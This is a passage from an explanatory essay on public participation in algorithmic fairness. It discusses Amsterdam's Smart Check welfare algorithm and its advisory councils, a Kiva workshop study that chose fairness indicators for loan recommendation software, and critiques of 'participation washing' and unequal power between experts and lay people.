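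Ending the pilot did not make the process fair, because caseworkers went back to flagging applicants without the algorithm. The city had tested them before the pilot and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that returning to caseworkers alone was also a decision, with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold software to a higher standard than officials. Van der Vliet answers that the council had always considered the old process discriminatory too. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with low benefits, paperwork and distrust, and de Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

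### Employees who speak for borrowers

Sometimes the people affected are too far away to consult easily. Kiva, an American non-profit, runs a website where 2.1 million people have made small loans to borrowers in 79 countries. Its recommendation software affects which borrowers a lender sees, and so who gets funded. For *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) held three workshops to choose ways of monitoring the software's fairness. All nine participants were Kiva employees.

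The employees raised problems that a measure of outcomes would miss. A clear photograph of a smiling face probably attracts more money, which is unfair to a borrower without a good camera. One employee suggested rotating loans through the best positions, as farmers' markets do with stalls. Another worried about "playing God" by deciding for lenders which loans deserved help.

When each group chose three indicators of fairness, the most popular included the funding rate of loans that were about to expire or nearly funded, and *lender conversion*, the number of lenders who become repeat users. Some employees argued that lenders who keep coming back will fund more borrowers. That is plausible, but conversion could rise while the same kinds of borrower kept failing to get loans. If borrowers had taken part, they might have pointed this out or asked for an indicator that no employee thought of.

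Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues explain that they had no access to lenders' details for privacy reasons, and that recruiting borrowers around the world would raise practical, language and ethical difficulties. They also warn that open participation can favour whoever is loudest or has the most free time. They defend starting with employees on the grounds that employees will decide what Kiva changes. This is true, and it makes the study useful to Kiva, but it also means that the researchers asked only the people with the power to decide.

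### Participation without power

Mona Sloane and colleagues call the misuse of consultation *participation washing*, after greenwashing, in which companies advertise green policies to hide pollution. They argue that organisations can use participation to make a system look legitimate while keeping control of it. They also point out that much participation is work that organisations profit from, often without paying for it or acknowledging it. Reading technical documents for months is a lot to ask of someone living on welfare. Paying participants helps, but it doesn't give them any say in the result.

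Gibin and colleagues argue that experts and lay people can negotiate what fairness means only if they have more equal power. They interviewed 29 experts, surveyed groups at risk of discrimination and held six workshops with migrants, women at risk of social exclusion and others. One expert described lenders who wanted software to be systematic, while their customers wanted it to be compassionate. The lender normally wins such a dispute because it owns the software. People's comfort with AI decisions can also depend on their status. One participant felt fine about them "because I am an educated white young male", while a migrant at one workshop expected a lower rating than an otherwise identical person.

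Rebalancing does not mean that lay people are always right. In Gibin and colleagues' comparison, only lay people asked for flexibility in individual cases, but they overlooked robustness, a system's ability to cope with unexpected conditions. Smart Check shows why both matter, since its results changed as soon as it was used on new applicants. Gibin and colleagues also acknowledge that the survey and workshops were small and unrepresentative, and one participant admitted to answering some questions with ChatGPT.

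Giving affected people a veto would be a stronger form of rebalancing, but someone would have to decide which people get it. Reweighting Smart Check helped non-Western applicants and hurt parents, so a council of migrants and a council of parents might have voted differently. Taxpayers and future applicants have interests too. A veto is easier to defend when a project mainly exposes one group to a new risk, as the Participation Council believed Smart Check did.

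Amsterdam has since replaced that council. The city's elected council abolished it in January 2024 because, according to the city government, an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). There is no evidence that the dispute over Smart Check was the cause. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) sets the rules for a successor of six to twelve members. The city must give the new council timely information and staff support, and must explicitly consider advice that arrives on time, but the council cannot stop an algorithm it advises against. The city's executive appoints the members, who receive only an expense allowance. Members of the old council cannot join, which the city justifies as a way to give other people a turn.
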